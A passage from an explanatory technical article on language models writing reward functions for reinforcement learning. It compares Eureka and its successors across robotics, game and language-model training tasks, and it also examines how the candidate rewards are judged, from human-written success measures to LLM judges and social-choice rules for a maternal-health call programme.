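GPT-4 might have reproduced expert rewards from its training data in slightly different code. To check, Ma and colleagues recorded the steps of each policy's training on the Isaac tasks, computed both Eureka's reward and the expert's for every step, and measured the Pearson correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards rise and fall together in proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.

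Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's and still led to better policies. A few correlated negatively, including one for the Shadow Hand (correlation −0.26, normalized score 1.45) and the cabinet reward that scored 11.98 (correlation −0.30). The correlations tended to be lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are further from the best possible on harder tasks, which leaves more room for different designs. But harder tasks also involve more variables, so two people writing rewards independently would probably differ more on them too.

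A low correlation rules out simple copying, but it doesn't prove that two rewards favour different behaviour. Suppose an agent reaches a goal in three steps, for which one reward function gives 0, 0 and 1 and another gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their correlation is −1, but both total 1. The second can be the first plus a shaping term, with no discounting and a potential Φ of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0 at the four positions. Reaching the goal is then the best policy under both.

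Such shaping never changes the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) describes a method called EPIC that therefore converts both rewards to a standard form without shaping before computing their correlation. Ma and colleagues used the raw rewards, so some of the differences they found may affect only how the agent learns the best policy.

The Eureka paper interprets the negative correlations as a sign that the method can discover new design principles. The cabinet reward does have a recognisable idea behind it, which is that once the drawer starts to move, opening it further is worth far more than anything else. Its term e^(20 × opening) reaches about 2,400 at the opening that F requires, while the two terms for the gripper's position can't exceed 1 each.

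The Shadow Hand reward looks more like a mistake that did not prevent learning. The simulator stores a rotation as four numbers, and each rotation has two equivalent versions with opposite signs. GPT-4's rotation term is 1.65 for a perfect match in one version and 1 in the other, and it is also 1 when the object is half a turn from the target. The highest value still belongs to a correct match, which may be why the policy learned the task.

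In both cases, F already defined the goal, and GPT-4 found an unusual way to reach it. The results show that very different reward formulas can produce high scores on the same test. But they don't show that GPT-4 understood the person's objective better than the expert did, because no one compared the policies with anything the person wanted beyond F.

Lee and colleagues ran Eureka with GPT-5 and asked a humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The robot kicked or threw the package there instead. Across four whole-body tasks, Eureka's policies succeeded 52% of the time, while policies trained with the benchmark's own dense rewards almost always failed. But a vision-language model scored videos of Eureka's policies at only 0.47 out of 1 for how well they followed the instructions.

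Sometimes F and the task description disagree. In the two-handed benchmark, the descriptions of two door tasks both ask for an open door to be closed. As printed, F defines success as a handle distance above 0.5 in one task and below 0.5 in the other, so at least one test seems to contradict its description. Eureka would still select the reward code that scores best on F, whether or not F matches the description. For qualities that are hard to express as an F, such as a natural gait, Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which a person's comments replace the log.

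### How far the "human-level" claim holds

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's reward design as human-level. One reason for caution is that Eureka uses F to choose its rewards, and the comparison with expert rewards uses F too. Eureka had up to 400 chances to find a reward that scored well on F, and the main results use the best of its five searches, whereas the expert rewards were used unchanged. Retraining with the final reward five times reduces the effect of a lucky run during the search, but the expert rewards still had no equivalent search.

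When Eureka started from expert-written rewards, it outperformed both those rewards and ordinary Eureka on every task tested. For pouring from a kettle, success rose from 11% to 91% after one revision. Part of Eureka's advantage over experts therefore comes from the search itself, which can also improve a reward written by a person.

The human baseline can also be low. The published expert reward for the kettle task succeeds only 11% of the time, and a determined engineer could write a better one. Across the two-handed tasks, the expert rewards succeeded 45.9% of the time on average.

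Taking the best of ten measurements from each training run probably favours Eureka as well. A policy whose success rate swings between 30% and 70% would score 70%, higher than one that stays at 50%. The same rule applied to every method, but Ma and colleagues note that on the two-handed tasks, training was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the expert ones.

However, the training settings favoured the experts. The benchmark designers had tuned the learning algorithm to work well with their own rewards, and Ma and colleagues left those settings unchanged. The food-and-water experiments showed that a reward can work under one algorithm and fail under another, so Eureka's rewards might have done even better with settings chosen for them.

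Independent tests give mixed support. Gao and colleagues reran Eureka on seven Isaac tasks with 80 candidates per task, a fifth of the original maximum. Higher numbers are better in every row:

| Task | Expert | Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.75 | 4.87 | 5.77 |
| Anymal (four-legged robot) | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.01 |
| Humanoid | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.44 |
| Quadcopter | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
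| Allegro Hand | 11.41 | 13.87 | 22.55 |
| Franka cabinet | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Shadow Hand | 8.56 | 10.81 | 12.27 |
| Average normalized score | 1 | 0.63 | 2.00 |

With GPT-4o, Eureka beat the expert on five tasks and fell short on Ant and Humanoid, though the Humanoid gap is well within the variation between training runs. Its average normalized score of 2.00, where the expert scores 1, overstates its typical advantage because almost half of that average comes from the cabinet task. The expert reward scored only 0.07 above the sparse one there, so Eureka's result converts to a normalized score of about 6.9. The other six tasks average about 1.2.

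With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka fell below the expert level overall. On three of the two-handed tasks, including block stacking, it didn't reach half of the expert's success rate even with 512 candidates. Gao and colleagues were testing Eureka as a rival to their own system, so they had little reason to get the best results from it. Lee and colleagues also had a rival system, but they found that Eureka with GPT-5 outperformed the expert rewards on 12 tabletop tasks, with 87% success against 74%.

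## Later systems for robots, games and language-model training

Most of Eureka's successors keep its cycle of writing reward functions, training agents on them and revising them, but change what information the language model receives from earlier rounds. In Eureka, the 15 losing candidates in each round don't influence later code.

### Searching a tree of rewards

In the tree that RF-Agent, the system by Gao and colleagues, builds during its search, each node holds a candidate with its score, its training log and a short note on the idea behind it. To choose which candidate to develop, the system starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

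(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ·(√(2·log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

Q begins as the candidate's score on F and moves towards the best score among its descendants. N counts visits, so the square root is large for branches the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. It helps early on, when every candidate may score close to zero.

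The weight λ shrinks as the search proceeds. Suppose the search has visited a parent 20 times, a strong branch (normalized Q of 1) 10 times and a weak branch (normalized Q of 0.2) once. Leaving out v, the strong branch scores 1.39 and the weak one 1.43 at λ = 0.5, so the search tries the weak branch again. At λ = 0.2 the scores are 1.16 and 0.69, so it chooses the strong branch.

The language model writing the reward then receives one of five instructions: change the reward's structure, adjust its weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the edits that led to the current reward, or write a deliberately different one. In one search for a reward for turning a cup, the model first added a term for the distance to the handle, then one to steady the cup's rotation, and then one to steady its movement.

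With 80 candidates per task on seven Isaac tasks, RF-Agent's average normalized score was 1.70 with GPT-4o-mini, against Eureka's 0.63. With GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00. The cabinet task inflates these averages, as it did for Eureka alone. Without it, the averages are about 1.25 against 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.34 against 1.19 with GPT-4o. RF-Agent's tree search therefore seems to help most when a weaker model writes the reward functions. Each new node still needs a full training run, so tree search doesn't reduce the compute needed.

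### Keeping the good parts

A language model that writes a whole new reward function each time can lose a useful term while fixing a bad one. *MLREF* describes a system that stores the terms as separate modules in a pool. Each module has a name, a list of inputs, code and a description of its purpose. A reward is a weighted sum of selected modules. Between rounds, the language model can add, delete or modify modules, or rewrite one together with its description. The system merges the modules from reward versions that trained well. If every version scores too far below the best score so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

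The system sets each module's weight by combining the language model's judgement with the correlation between that module's reward and the policy's performance during training, allowing for a delay. This correlation can be misleading because a term that keeps a robot upright may reach its maximum almost at once and then stay flat, so its correlation with performance is low even if the robot would fall over without it.

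The researchers tested the system on three tasks with individual parts removed. Average performance fell to 73% of the full system's without the pool, 64% without the weighting method, and 53% without the step in which the language model analyses the task and the training results before editing. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that writes the reward functions, with the older GPT-4o reduced it to 41%, so the choice of model mattered more than any one of these parts.

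*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* presents a way to find the terms that need the most work. The language model writes several versions of each term, and the system compares them both as text and by meaning. A term's uncertainty is

U = 1 − max(text similarity, similarity in meaning)

The language model then rewrites the terms with a high U, and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants in each term separately. U can be low even when a term is wrong, because every version may contain the same error. For example, if the person asked for a rise of 0.2 m but every version of the lifting term aims for a height of 0.2 m, U will be close to zero.

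The method in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards* scored 5.62 on the Isaac tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka, and succeeded on 65.6% of attempts at the two-handed tasks, compared with 55.3% for Eureka. The paper reports that with the uncertainty step, reaching a given performance took 20% less training. It doesn't give the total number of training runs for either system, so a larger search could partly explain the higher scores.

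### Comparisons at equal cost

*MLREF* compares three systems under more controlled conditions, using the same language model and almost the same number of training runs for each. The row without the cabinet task is recalculated from the published task scores.

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs per search | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| Seven Isaac tasks, average normalized score | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
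| Same tasks without the cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Ten two-handed tasks, average success | 66.4% | 65.1% | 70.8% |

Excluding the cabinet task, Eureka has the highest average on the Isaac tasks. MLREF has the highest average on the two-handed tasks, but it ranks first on only two of the ten, while Eureka ranks first on five. Many of these scores vary widely between training runs. Eureka's average success rate for lifting a pot with both hands was 57%, with a standard deviation of 46 points, which suggests that the agent learned the task in some runs and hardly learned it at all in others.

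*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a broader test of six published methods, including Eureka and RF-Agent. The researchers rebuilt the methods in one framework and ran them on up to 21 robotic tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the reward functions. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several populations of reward functions and creates new ones by altering or combining their members, performed best. No other method consistently beat the rest. The sixth method, CARD, used about a tenth as much training and performed worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

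The same researchers tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped. Two of these were summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model that writes the reward function, and keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward was highest.

They also compared several rounds of revision with the same number of first attempts, which the original Eureka experiments had not done. On ten tabletop tasks, 80 first attempts with no feedback did at least as well as Eureka's five rounds of 16. The tasks may be too easy to show much difference, since most searches solved seven of them. With only 16 candidates in total, feedback helped on three of the harder tasks. Revision seems to matter most when few training runs are available and the first attempts fail.

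### Coding agents that run the search

In all these systems, a fixed program decides which old results the writer sees. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) lets a language-model agent make that decision. The agent works in a folder that contains every earlier candidate with its score, training curves and error messages. Before each round, it searches these files with ordinary command-line tools, writes notes on what went wrong and what to try next, and submits a new batch of reward code. The researchers had found that in a tree search over seven tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in any later prompt.

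Every method had 128 training runs per search and used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7. On ten two-handed tasks, the agent's average success was 91.8%, compared with 79.2% for Eureka and 70.7% for RF-Agent. It had the best score on seven of the tasks, and after 64 runs it had passed every rival's final average. Its lead over Eureka was 12.6 percentage points, while MLREF's lead on the same ten tasks was 4.4 points, though with a different language model and a smaller budget. These figures are the best scores from each search, so luck raises them somewhat for every method.

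The advantage depended on the task. The agent scored almost three times the average of the systems it was compared with in power-grid control, where useful feedback is rare, but slightly below average in traffic-signal control, where the policy gets feedback on delays at every step.

A separate program trains the policies and computes F, and the agent has no tool to run or change it. A fixed schedule determines when the agent refines the best reward and when it starts afresh. When Li and colleagues gave a standard coding agent the same task, language model and budget without this structure, it lost most of the gain on the power grid. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for four-legged robots, in which a coding agent edits code, launches experiments and sorts through logs, while people direct each wave of research.

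### Rewards for subtasks and skills

A language model can also deal with a hard task by dividing it. Zhang and colleagues' Progress Reward Model, which rewards changes in estimated progress, uses a single response from GPT-4o to split the task into subtasks such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object". The response includes the progress function Φ and a function Ψ that identifies the current subtask from the state. The policy receives the name of the current subtask, encoded as numbers, along with its usual observations.

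These subtask names helped policies learn faster and transfer to new tasks. A policy trained with them to open a tap did better at unfamiliar tasks, such as pressing a button, than one trained without them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, adding the progress reward has the same effect as raising every initial estimate by Φ(s). A good Φ therefore starts the agent closer to the right values, but a poor one adds errors that the agent must correct. The proof doesn't cover the more complex algorithms used in the experiments.

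Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with Eureka, so their results don't show whether working without a search lowers performance, or by how much.

Language models have also written rewards for long games. Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft takes a long chain of steps, and an agent that acts at random will almost never complete it. *Auto MC-Reward* (2024) uses language models in three roles: writing the reward code, checking it for errors, and studying failed rollouts to suggest changes. If the agent keeps dying in lava, for instance, the next version of the code can penalise it for going near lava.

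*MaestroMotif* (2024) uses language models to teach an agent individual skills in NetHack, a dungeon game with a text-like display. People describe each skill in words, and the system derives a reward for it from a language model's judgements of recorded play rather than from reward code. Kwon and colleagues also used a model's feedback as the reward in their negotiation experiments. In *MaestroMotif*, the language model writes code only to decide when each skill can start and stop and which one to use next.

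A reward for one skill can be much narrower than a reward for the whole game. A reward for finding the stairs can ignore food, because another skill can take over when the character gets hungry. If it were the only reward, the agent would keep descending until it starved. Dividing the game into skills makes each reward easier to write, but it moves the trade-off between food and progress into the code that switches skills, so anyone who wants to know how the agent weighs survival has to read that code as well as the rewards.

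### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy for a real robot must also cope with physics that the simulator models inaccurately. Engineers often use domain randomization, which varies physical properties such as friction during training. A policy that can walk on both slippery and rough simulated floors is more likely to work on a real floor whose friction nobody has measured. Engineers must choose the ranges carefully, because a very narrow range may exclude the real conditions and a very wide one can make the task impossible to learn.

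*DrEureka* (2024), by several of the Eureka researchers, has the language model write the reward and also choose the ranges over which physical properties vary during training. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the method begins with a Eureka search whose prompt also asks for stable, smooth motion. The system then tests the resulting policy under different physical conditions to find how far each property can change before the policy fails. The language model writes several sets of training ranges within those limits, and the researchers compare the resulting policies on the real robot. In one demonstration, a four-legged robot walked on top of a yoga ball.

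The request for smooth motion is necessary because a simulator usually leaves out the damage that violent motion causes, such as overheated motors and cracked legs. If both the reward and F measure only forward speed, a policy that slams its feet into the ground scores no worse, and the search may even select it for being slightly faster. Varying the friction won't solve this, since a violent gait can work on many kinds of floor. The reward has to penalise violent motion explicitly, for example by penalising motor force or sudden changes between actions. In *DrEureka*, people ask for safe motion in general terms, and the language model decides what to penalise and how heavily.

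Leaving out such terms can endanger people as well as hardware. In a simulated care task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy trained on a generated reward earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

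When training moves to a real robot, reward code can no longer read exact positions from the simulator. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a coding agent that built a camera-based reward for fastening a zip tie. People recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and set targets for accuracy and speed. The agent experimented with an image-recognition model until it had a test that used two camera views and ran within 150 milliseconds. It could study its mistakes on the labelled examples but could not train on them or change how the system calculated its accuracy. This process checks the reward before any robot trains on it, which Eureka does not do.

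### Rewards for training language models

Language models can also write the rewards for training other language models. The policy is then a model that answers questions, and each answer is an action to score. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches a growing library for a reward suited to each question. If it finds none, a GPT-5 agent either downloads an existing reward model (a neural network trained to score answers) or writes a Python scoring script. For a mathematics problem, the script might extract the final number and compare it with a reference answer.

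People specify less here than in the robotic systems, since nobody describes each task. A language model labels the type of question in at most three words, suggests three to five ways to score answers, and implements one. People choose the datasets, which often include correct answers, but GPT-5 wrote the missing reference answers.

The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

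(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If a script gives a reward of 1 to one answer out of eight and 0 to the rest, the favoured answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If the script picks a wrong answer by mistake, training encourages that answer just as strongly as it would a correct one. A script that crashes is less dangerous, because the system can detect the crash and discard the script.

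In *RLAR*, the code agent wrote 118 scripts, and 112 of them (94.9%) ran directly in the system's standard format. This is the paper's best-known figure, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many scripts scored answers correctly. Of the 118, 102 applied explicit rules, with names such as "Keyword_Coverage" and "Clarity". A script that counts keywords can run without errors and still give full marks to an answer that lists the right words in a meaningless order.

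The trained models' scores are indirect evidence that many of the rewards were useful. With these rewards, Qwen3-8B's average score across tests of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation rose from 29.1 to 47.2. It reached 44.4 with rewards designed by people and 45.9 when GPT-5 graded every answer, which used about five times as many tokens and four times as many GPU hours. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to write scripts, performance in mathematics and programming dropped significantly.

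The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 32.0% to 93.7%. The test counts a correct answer as wrong unless it follows four hash marks. Three existing reward models did not enforce this rule, and the models trained with them scored 0% because they put their answers in the format of a different dataset. Much of the rise to 93.7% may therefore come from learning the answer format rather than from better arithmetic.

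## Who decides which reward is kept

Writing many rewards helps only if the system can pick out a good one. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scores highest on F, the person's task metric, so it can discard rewards that result from misreading the task. Suppose the language model takes "clear the table" to mean that nothing should touch the tabletop, while F counts unbroken dishes in the kitchen. A robot that sweeps the plates onto the floor earns a high reward but scores zero on F. The search then drops that reward without anyone having to find the misreading in the code.

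Without an F, the language model may have to judge the results as well. If it judges success by whether the tabletop is bare, it will accept the robot that broke the plates. Any mistake in how it interprets the task then affects both the reward code and the choice between candidates. Writing more candidates won't correct the mistake, because the model will keep choosing the ones that match its interpretation.

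### A measure written by a person

F can compare trained policies even when, as Gao and colleagues note, it is too sparse to train on well. But the person who writes F also has to interpret the task. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, wrote measures for five simulated tasks. For the task of making a quadcopter "reach and hover near a fixed position", they measured its average distance from that position over the whole flight. A quadcopter that arrives late and then hovers perfectly can score the same as one that arrives early and wobbles. The task description doesn't specify which is better, so the comparison depends on how the writer interpreted it when choosing the formula, which is then used to score every candidate.

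For some tasks, nobody has a usable F. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a driver for a racing game that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Good sportsmanship is as hard to put into a formula as a natural gait, and having experts judge every candidate would be slow and expensive.

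### Checking a reward against known successes

A less demanding option is to record which attempts succeeded. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, use this information in CARD, a system that tries to avoid unnecessary training runs. CARD trains a policy on its first reward function and saves the successful and failed rollouts. After each revision, it calculates the reward the new function would have given those rollouts. If the successful ones don't score higher than the failed ones, CARD skips the training run and sends the result and details of two rollouts to GPT-4 for another revision of the code.

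In its strict form, the test requires every successful rollout to have a higher average reward per step than every failed one. In practice, CARD allows some exceptions by setting the threshold at 80% correct rankings.

The test uses averages because many simulators end a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds. Failed rollouts last longer and can collect more reward in total, even under a reward that seems sensible at each step. But averaging can hide a serious fault, as these illustrative numbers show:

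| Rollout | Steps | Reward per step | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Failed | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |

The reward passes the test, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. But training maximises the total, so it favours a robot that stays near the goal and never finishes. Discounting at γ = 0.99 doesn't help, because the totals become 31.6 for finishing and 43.3 for staying near the goal. Most participants in the food-and-water experiment made a similar mistake.

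Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot-arm tasks, and on 10 of them its policies matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards. CARD used about 14,000 tokens of language-model input and output per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. In a door-unlocking task, GPT-4's first revision added a term for rotation, which had no effect. After the ranking test, GPT-4 removed that term and added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose significantly.

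On two tasks, pressing a handle and turning on a tap, performance fell considerably after a third revision of the reward function. Keeping the best version from any round, as Eureka does, would have avoided this loss.

Sun and colleagues present the ranking test as a way to avoid needing a ground-truth reward, but the test still needs a reliable label for each rollout. In their experiments, the benchmarks supplied the labels, so a person had already defined success. The labels also don't distinguish a gentle success from a violent one.

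### Measures written by a language model

Cardenoso and Caarls go further and have a language model write the measure of success. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a description of the robot and the task in ordinary language, without source code or an F. After it has trained policies on the first batch of rewards, it builds a judge in three steps:

1. A language model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a numerical measure.
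2. It writes code that calculates this measure from recorded states and actions.
3. It writes a second function that ranks the candidates, for example by putting the fastest first.

LEARN-Opt creates three judges and selects the best reward by majority vote among them. It uses the same judges in every later round, so a mistaken measure can misdirect the whole search. Voting helps when one judge makes an error that the others avoid, but not when the task description leads all three to the same misreading.

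To find out what the human measures contribute, Cardenoso and Caarls ran the system with its own measures and again with theirs, ten times per task. The figures below are scores on the human measures for policies trained with the same random seed as in the search. Lower is better for the quadcopter and higher is better for the other tasks.

| Task | Average run, own measures | Average run, human measures | Best run, own measures | Best run, human measures |
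|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (distance) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Ant (speed) | 6.27 | 8.12 | 8.33 | 8.77 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 4.93 | 5.33 | 5.71 | 5.70 |
| Cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The best runs with and without human measures are almost equal, but the average run is better with them, especially for the quadcopter and the ant. The human measures seem to help mainly by preventing bad runs. On the fifth task, balancing a pole, they gave no such advantage when the researchers retrained with new random seeds.

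The best runs depend on people more than they appear to, because Cardenoso and Caarls used their own measures to identify them. A user without F would have ten finished rewards and no outside way to tell which was best. The researchers also used their measures to choose the number of judges, checking across 150 sets of results how often the vote picked the same candidate as the human measure. Agreement improved as they added judges, up to three, but got worse when each judge used more measures.

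The tasks were also easy to turn into numbers. The instruction "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" nearly specifies forward speed as the measure, so a language model has little room to misread it. The experiment doesn't show how LEARN-Opt would handle a goal that is harder to measure, such as good sportsmanship.

### A language model as the judge

In the racing experiment, each round produced five trained drivers. The language model GPT-4.1 compared every pair using video and driving data and chose the better driver. A statistical model ranked the drivers from these choices, and the top driver's reward became the starting point for the next round.

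GPT-4.1's judgements were close to human ones. Ten people who knew the game compared some of the same pairs, and the model agreed with them 74.1% of the time, while they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. With video alone, the model's agreement fell to 63.0%, so it relied heavily on the driving data.

Even with good comparisons, the results depended on who wrote the comments. GPT-4.1 picked each round's winner in both versions. In the standard version, one of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round. All ten final drivers met the limits on collisions and leaving the track, which were based on drivers trained with an expert-designed reward. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten did. One possible reason is that a comparison shows which driver is best but not whether that driver is good enough, so if all five cut corners,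 one of them still wins.

### Allocating health workers' calls

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, removed the person from this loop. They worked with ARMMAN, a non-profit in India that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Some mothers stop listening. A call from a health worker can bring them back, but there are far too few health workers to call everyone, so the policy has to decide whom to call.

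The researchers built a simulation from anonymised data on 7,668 mothers and did not use the system in the real programme. A mother counts as engaged if she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds. She can become engaged or disengaged whether or not anyone calls her, with probabilities estimated from the data. This is a restless multi-armed bandit problem, in which each mother is an "arm" and the planner can act on only a few arms at a time. The default reward is 1 for each engaged mother and 0 for each disengaged mother.

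A health expert might want to change these priorities, for instance to "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution" while still prioritising everyone. The Decision-Language Model handles such a request as follows:

1. Google's Gemini Pro reads the request and a list of the mothers' recorded features, such as age, income, education and phone ownership, and writes two candidate rewards.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward and simulates the results.
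3. It calculates each group's share of all the engagement in the simulation, such as the percentage from mothers aged 51 to 60.
4. Gemini Pro reads the request, the two rewards and these percentages, and picks the better reward. Its choice becomes an example for the next round.

The system runs two rounds. To grade the result, Behari and colleagues wrote their own reward for each of 16 requests, which Gemini Pro never saw during the search. They used these rewards as F and calculated

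(result − result of random calls) / (result of the human-written reward − result of random calls)

A score of 0 means no better than calling mothers at random, and 1 means as good as training on the human-written reward. The old default reward scored 0.57 on average. Gemini Pro's first attempts, with no selection or revision, scored 0.87, and the full system scored 0.93.

Selection and revision led to a statistically significant improvement on 8 of the 16 requests and lowered the score on 4. For a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest mothers, the first reward scored 1.00 and the final one 0.92. Gemini Pro had no information showing that it had matched the human-written reward and should stop.

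The average of 0.93 also benefits from help in the prompt. Every human-written reward has the form

0.1 × engaged + 2 × engaged × (member of the chosen group)

and the prompt contains a worked example with exactly this form and these weights. Gemini Pro mainly had to fill in the group. For the request about the oldest mothers, the example even shows which feature represents old age.

The human-written rewards are also questionable interpretations of the requests. Under this formula, an engaged mother in the chosen group is worth 2.1 and any other engaged mother 0.1. The request was to focus "slightly" on the group, but its members count 21 times as much. In one published example, Gemini Pro's revised reward gave the oldest mothers 1.2 and everyone else 1.0, which seems closer to what "slightly" means. The scores measure agreement with the researchers' formula, which isn't quite the same as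 agreement with the request.

Behari and colleagues also argue mathematically that a language model can find good weights by this kind of search. They assume that the model has already identified the right features and that its rating never falls when every weight moves closer to the person's intended value. The search increases one weight at a time by a fixed factor, often 10, until the rating stops improving. They prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could carry out these steps.

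The proof doesn't show that Gemini Pro works this way. With two weights and five possible values for each, the search could need around ten trials, but the experiment allowed only four candidates per request. More importantly, the monotone assumption already requires the model's judgement to track the person's intentions, so it can fail when the model has misread the request.

### When the request is ambiguous

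One of the 16 requests put this to the test. It asked the system to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" that could indicate at-risk mothers, and to give those mothers slight preference. The researchers labelled it "Technically Challenged". Their own reward favours mothers who use a husband's or family member's phone, and it is identical to their reward for another request that asks outright for women who don't own a phone. A published example shows what Gemini Pro wrote instead:

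| Version | Mothers who get extra weight |
|---|---|
| Human-written reward | Those who use a husband's phone or a family phone |
| Gemini Pro, first attempt | Those who are illiterate, use a husband's phone or take calls in the evening |
| Gemini Pro, after revision | Those who use a husband's phone and are registered with an NGO, ARMMAN or a health centre |

The revision removed illiteracy and evening calls but didn't add family phones, and it introduced a condition about registration that nobody had asked for. That condition may have no effect, because the three kinds of registration account for 100% of engagement in all the published simulation results and so seem to cover every mother. In that case, the revised reward favours mothers who use a husband's phone but not those who use a family phone, whom the researchers also had in mind.

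Illiteracy and call times are plausible guesses. A mother who can take calls only in the evening may well be hard to reach. The model was asked to infer the challenges, and phone ownership is just one reasonable answer. An F based on phone ownership would have pushed the search towards the researchers' answer. Gemini Pro had only the sentence to work from, so it judged the results by the same uncertain interpretation it had used to write the rewards.

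In another published run on this request, Gemini Pro chose between two rewards. The first included both kinds of borrowed phone, but only for certain age groups. The second gave extra weight to young mothers, Gujarati speakers and mothers with a family phone. Gemini Pro chose the second, which Behari and colleagues treat as a mistake because it uses only one of the two relevant features.

In the simulated results, however, mothers without their own phone accounted for 65.3% of engagement under the first reward and 66.2% under the second, so Gemini Pro chose the reward with the slightly better outcome for the intended group. The difference is too small to mean much. The two policies produced nearly the same percentages for every group, although their rewards had little in common, so the percentages gave Gemini Pro very little to judge by. They also didn't show how large each group was or how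 engaged it would have been without the new reward.

Despite these problems, the average score for this request rose from 0.79 to 0.92 after selection and revision. Behari and colleagues suggest that Gemini Pro found other features that correlate with not owning a phone. The policy would then help the right mothers partly by coincidence, and the same reward might fail in a region where that correlation doesn't hold. They recommend that health experts check the simulated results and step in when a request is unclear.

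### Letting the user choose the trade-off

Requests can also be difficult because they ask for two things at once. If a health worker wants to prioritise both low-income mothers and older mothers, calling more of one group often means calling fewer of the other. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the Decision-Language Model handled such trade-offs unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes chose a reward even though another candidate was better for both. In tests on synthetic data, the worse-off of the two prioritised groups was on average 7.8% less engaged than under the default policy.

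One proposed system, the Social Choice Language Model, is named after the field that studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. A language model still writes the rewards, 20 per request, but no longer makes the final choice. The system scores each reward separately on each part of the request, then uses a rule the user selected to combine the scores and pick the winner.

Verma and colleagues test three rules. The utilitarian rule picks the reward with the highest sum of scores, the Nash rule the highest product, and the egalitarian rule the highest minimum. With these made-up scores, each rule picks a different reward:

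| Reward | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |
| D | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, which does the most good in total but almost nothing for older mothers. The egalitarian rule picks C, where neither group falls far behind. The Nash rule picks B, a compromise. No rule picks D, because B and C are better for both groups.

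All three belong to one family of formulas. For l scores s₁ to s_l, the generalised mean is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_l^p) / l)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks rewards as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum, so a lower p gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst. The scores have to be positive, since two negative scores would multiply to a positive product.

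The scale of the scores can also change the choice. If the older mothers' scores in the table were twice as large, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules would both switch to B. The Nash rule would still pick B, because doubling one column doubles every product. Verma and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring each score as a percentage change from the default policy.

When a request includes an instruction such as "prioritise low-income mothers", the scores for that instruction still come from a language model. In the more accurate version, the Decision-Language Model writes a reward for that instruction alone, and the system uses it to score all 20 candidates in simulation. In a version that needs less computation, a language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5.

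Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from inaccurate scores. Suppose every score lies between α times the true value and 1/α times it, where α is at most 1. The chosen reward then falls short of the best achievable result by at most a fraction 1 − α². The loss is at most 19% when α = 0.9 and could reach 75% when α = 0.5. A misread request could produce an even lower α, and the system would have no way to detect it.

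### Gains and side effects

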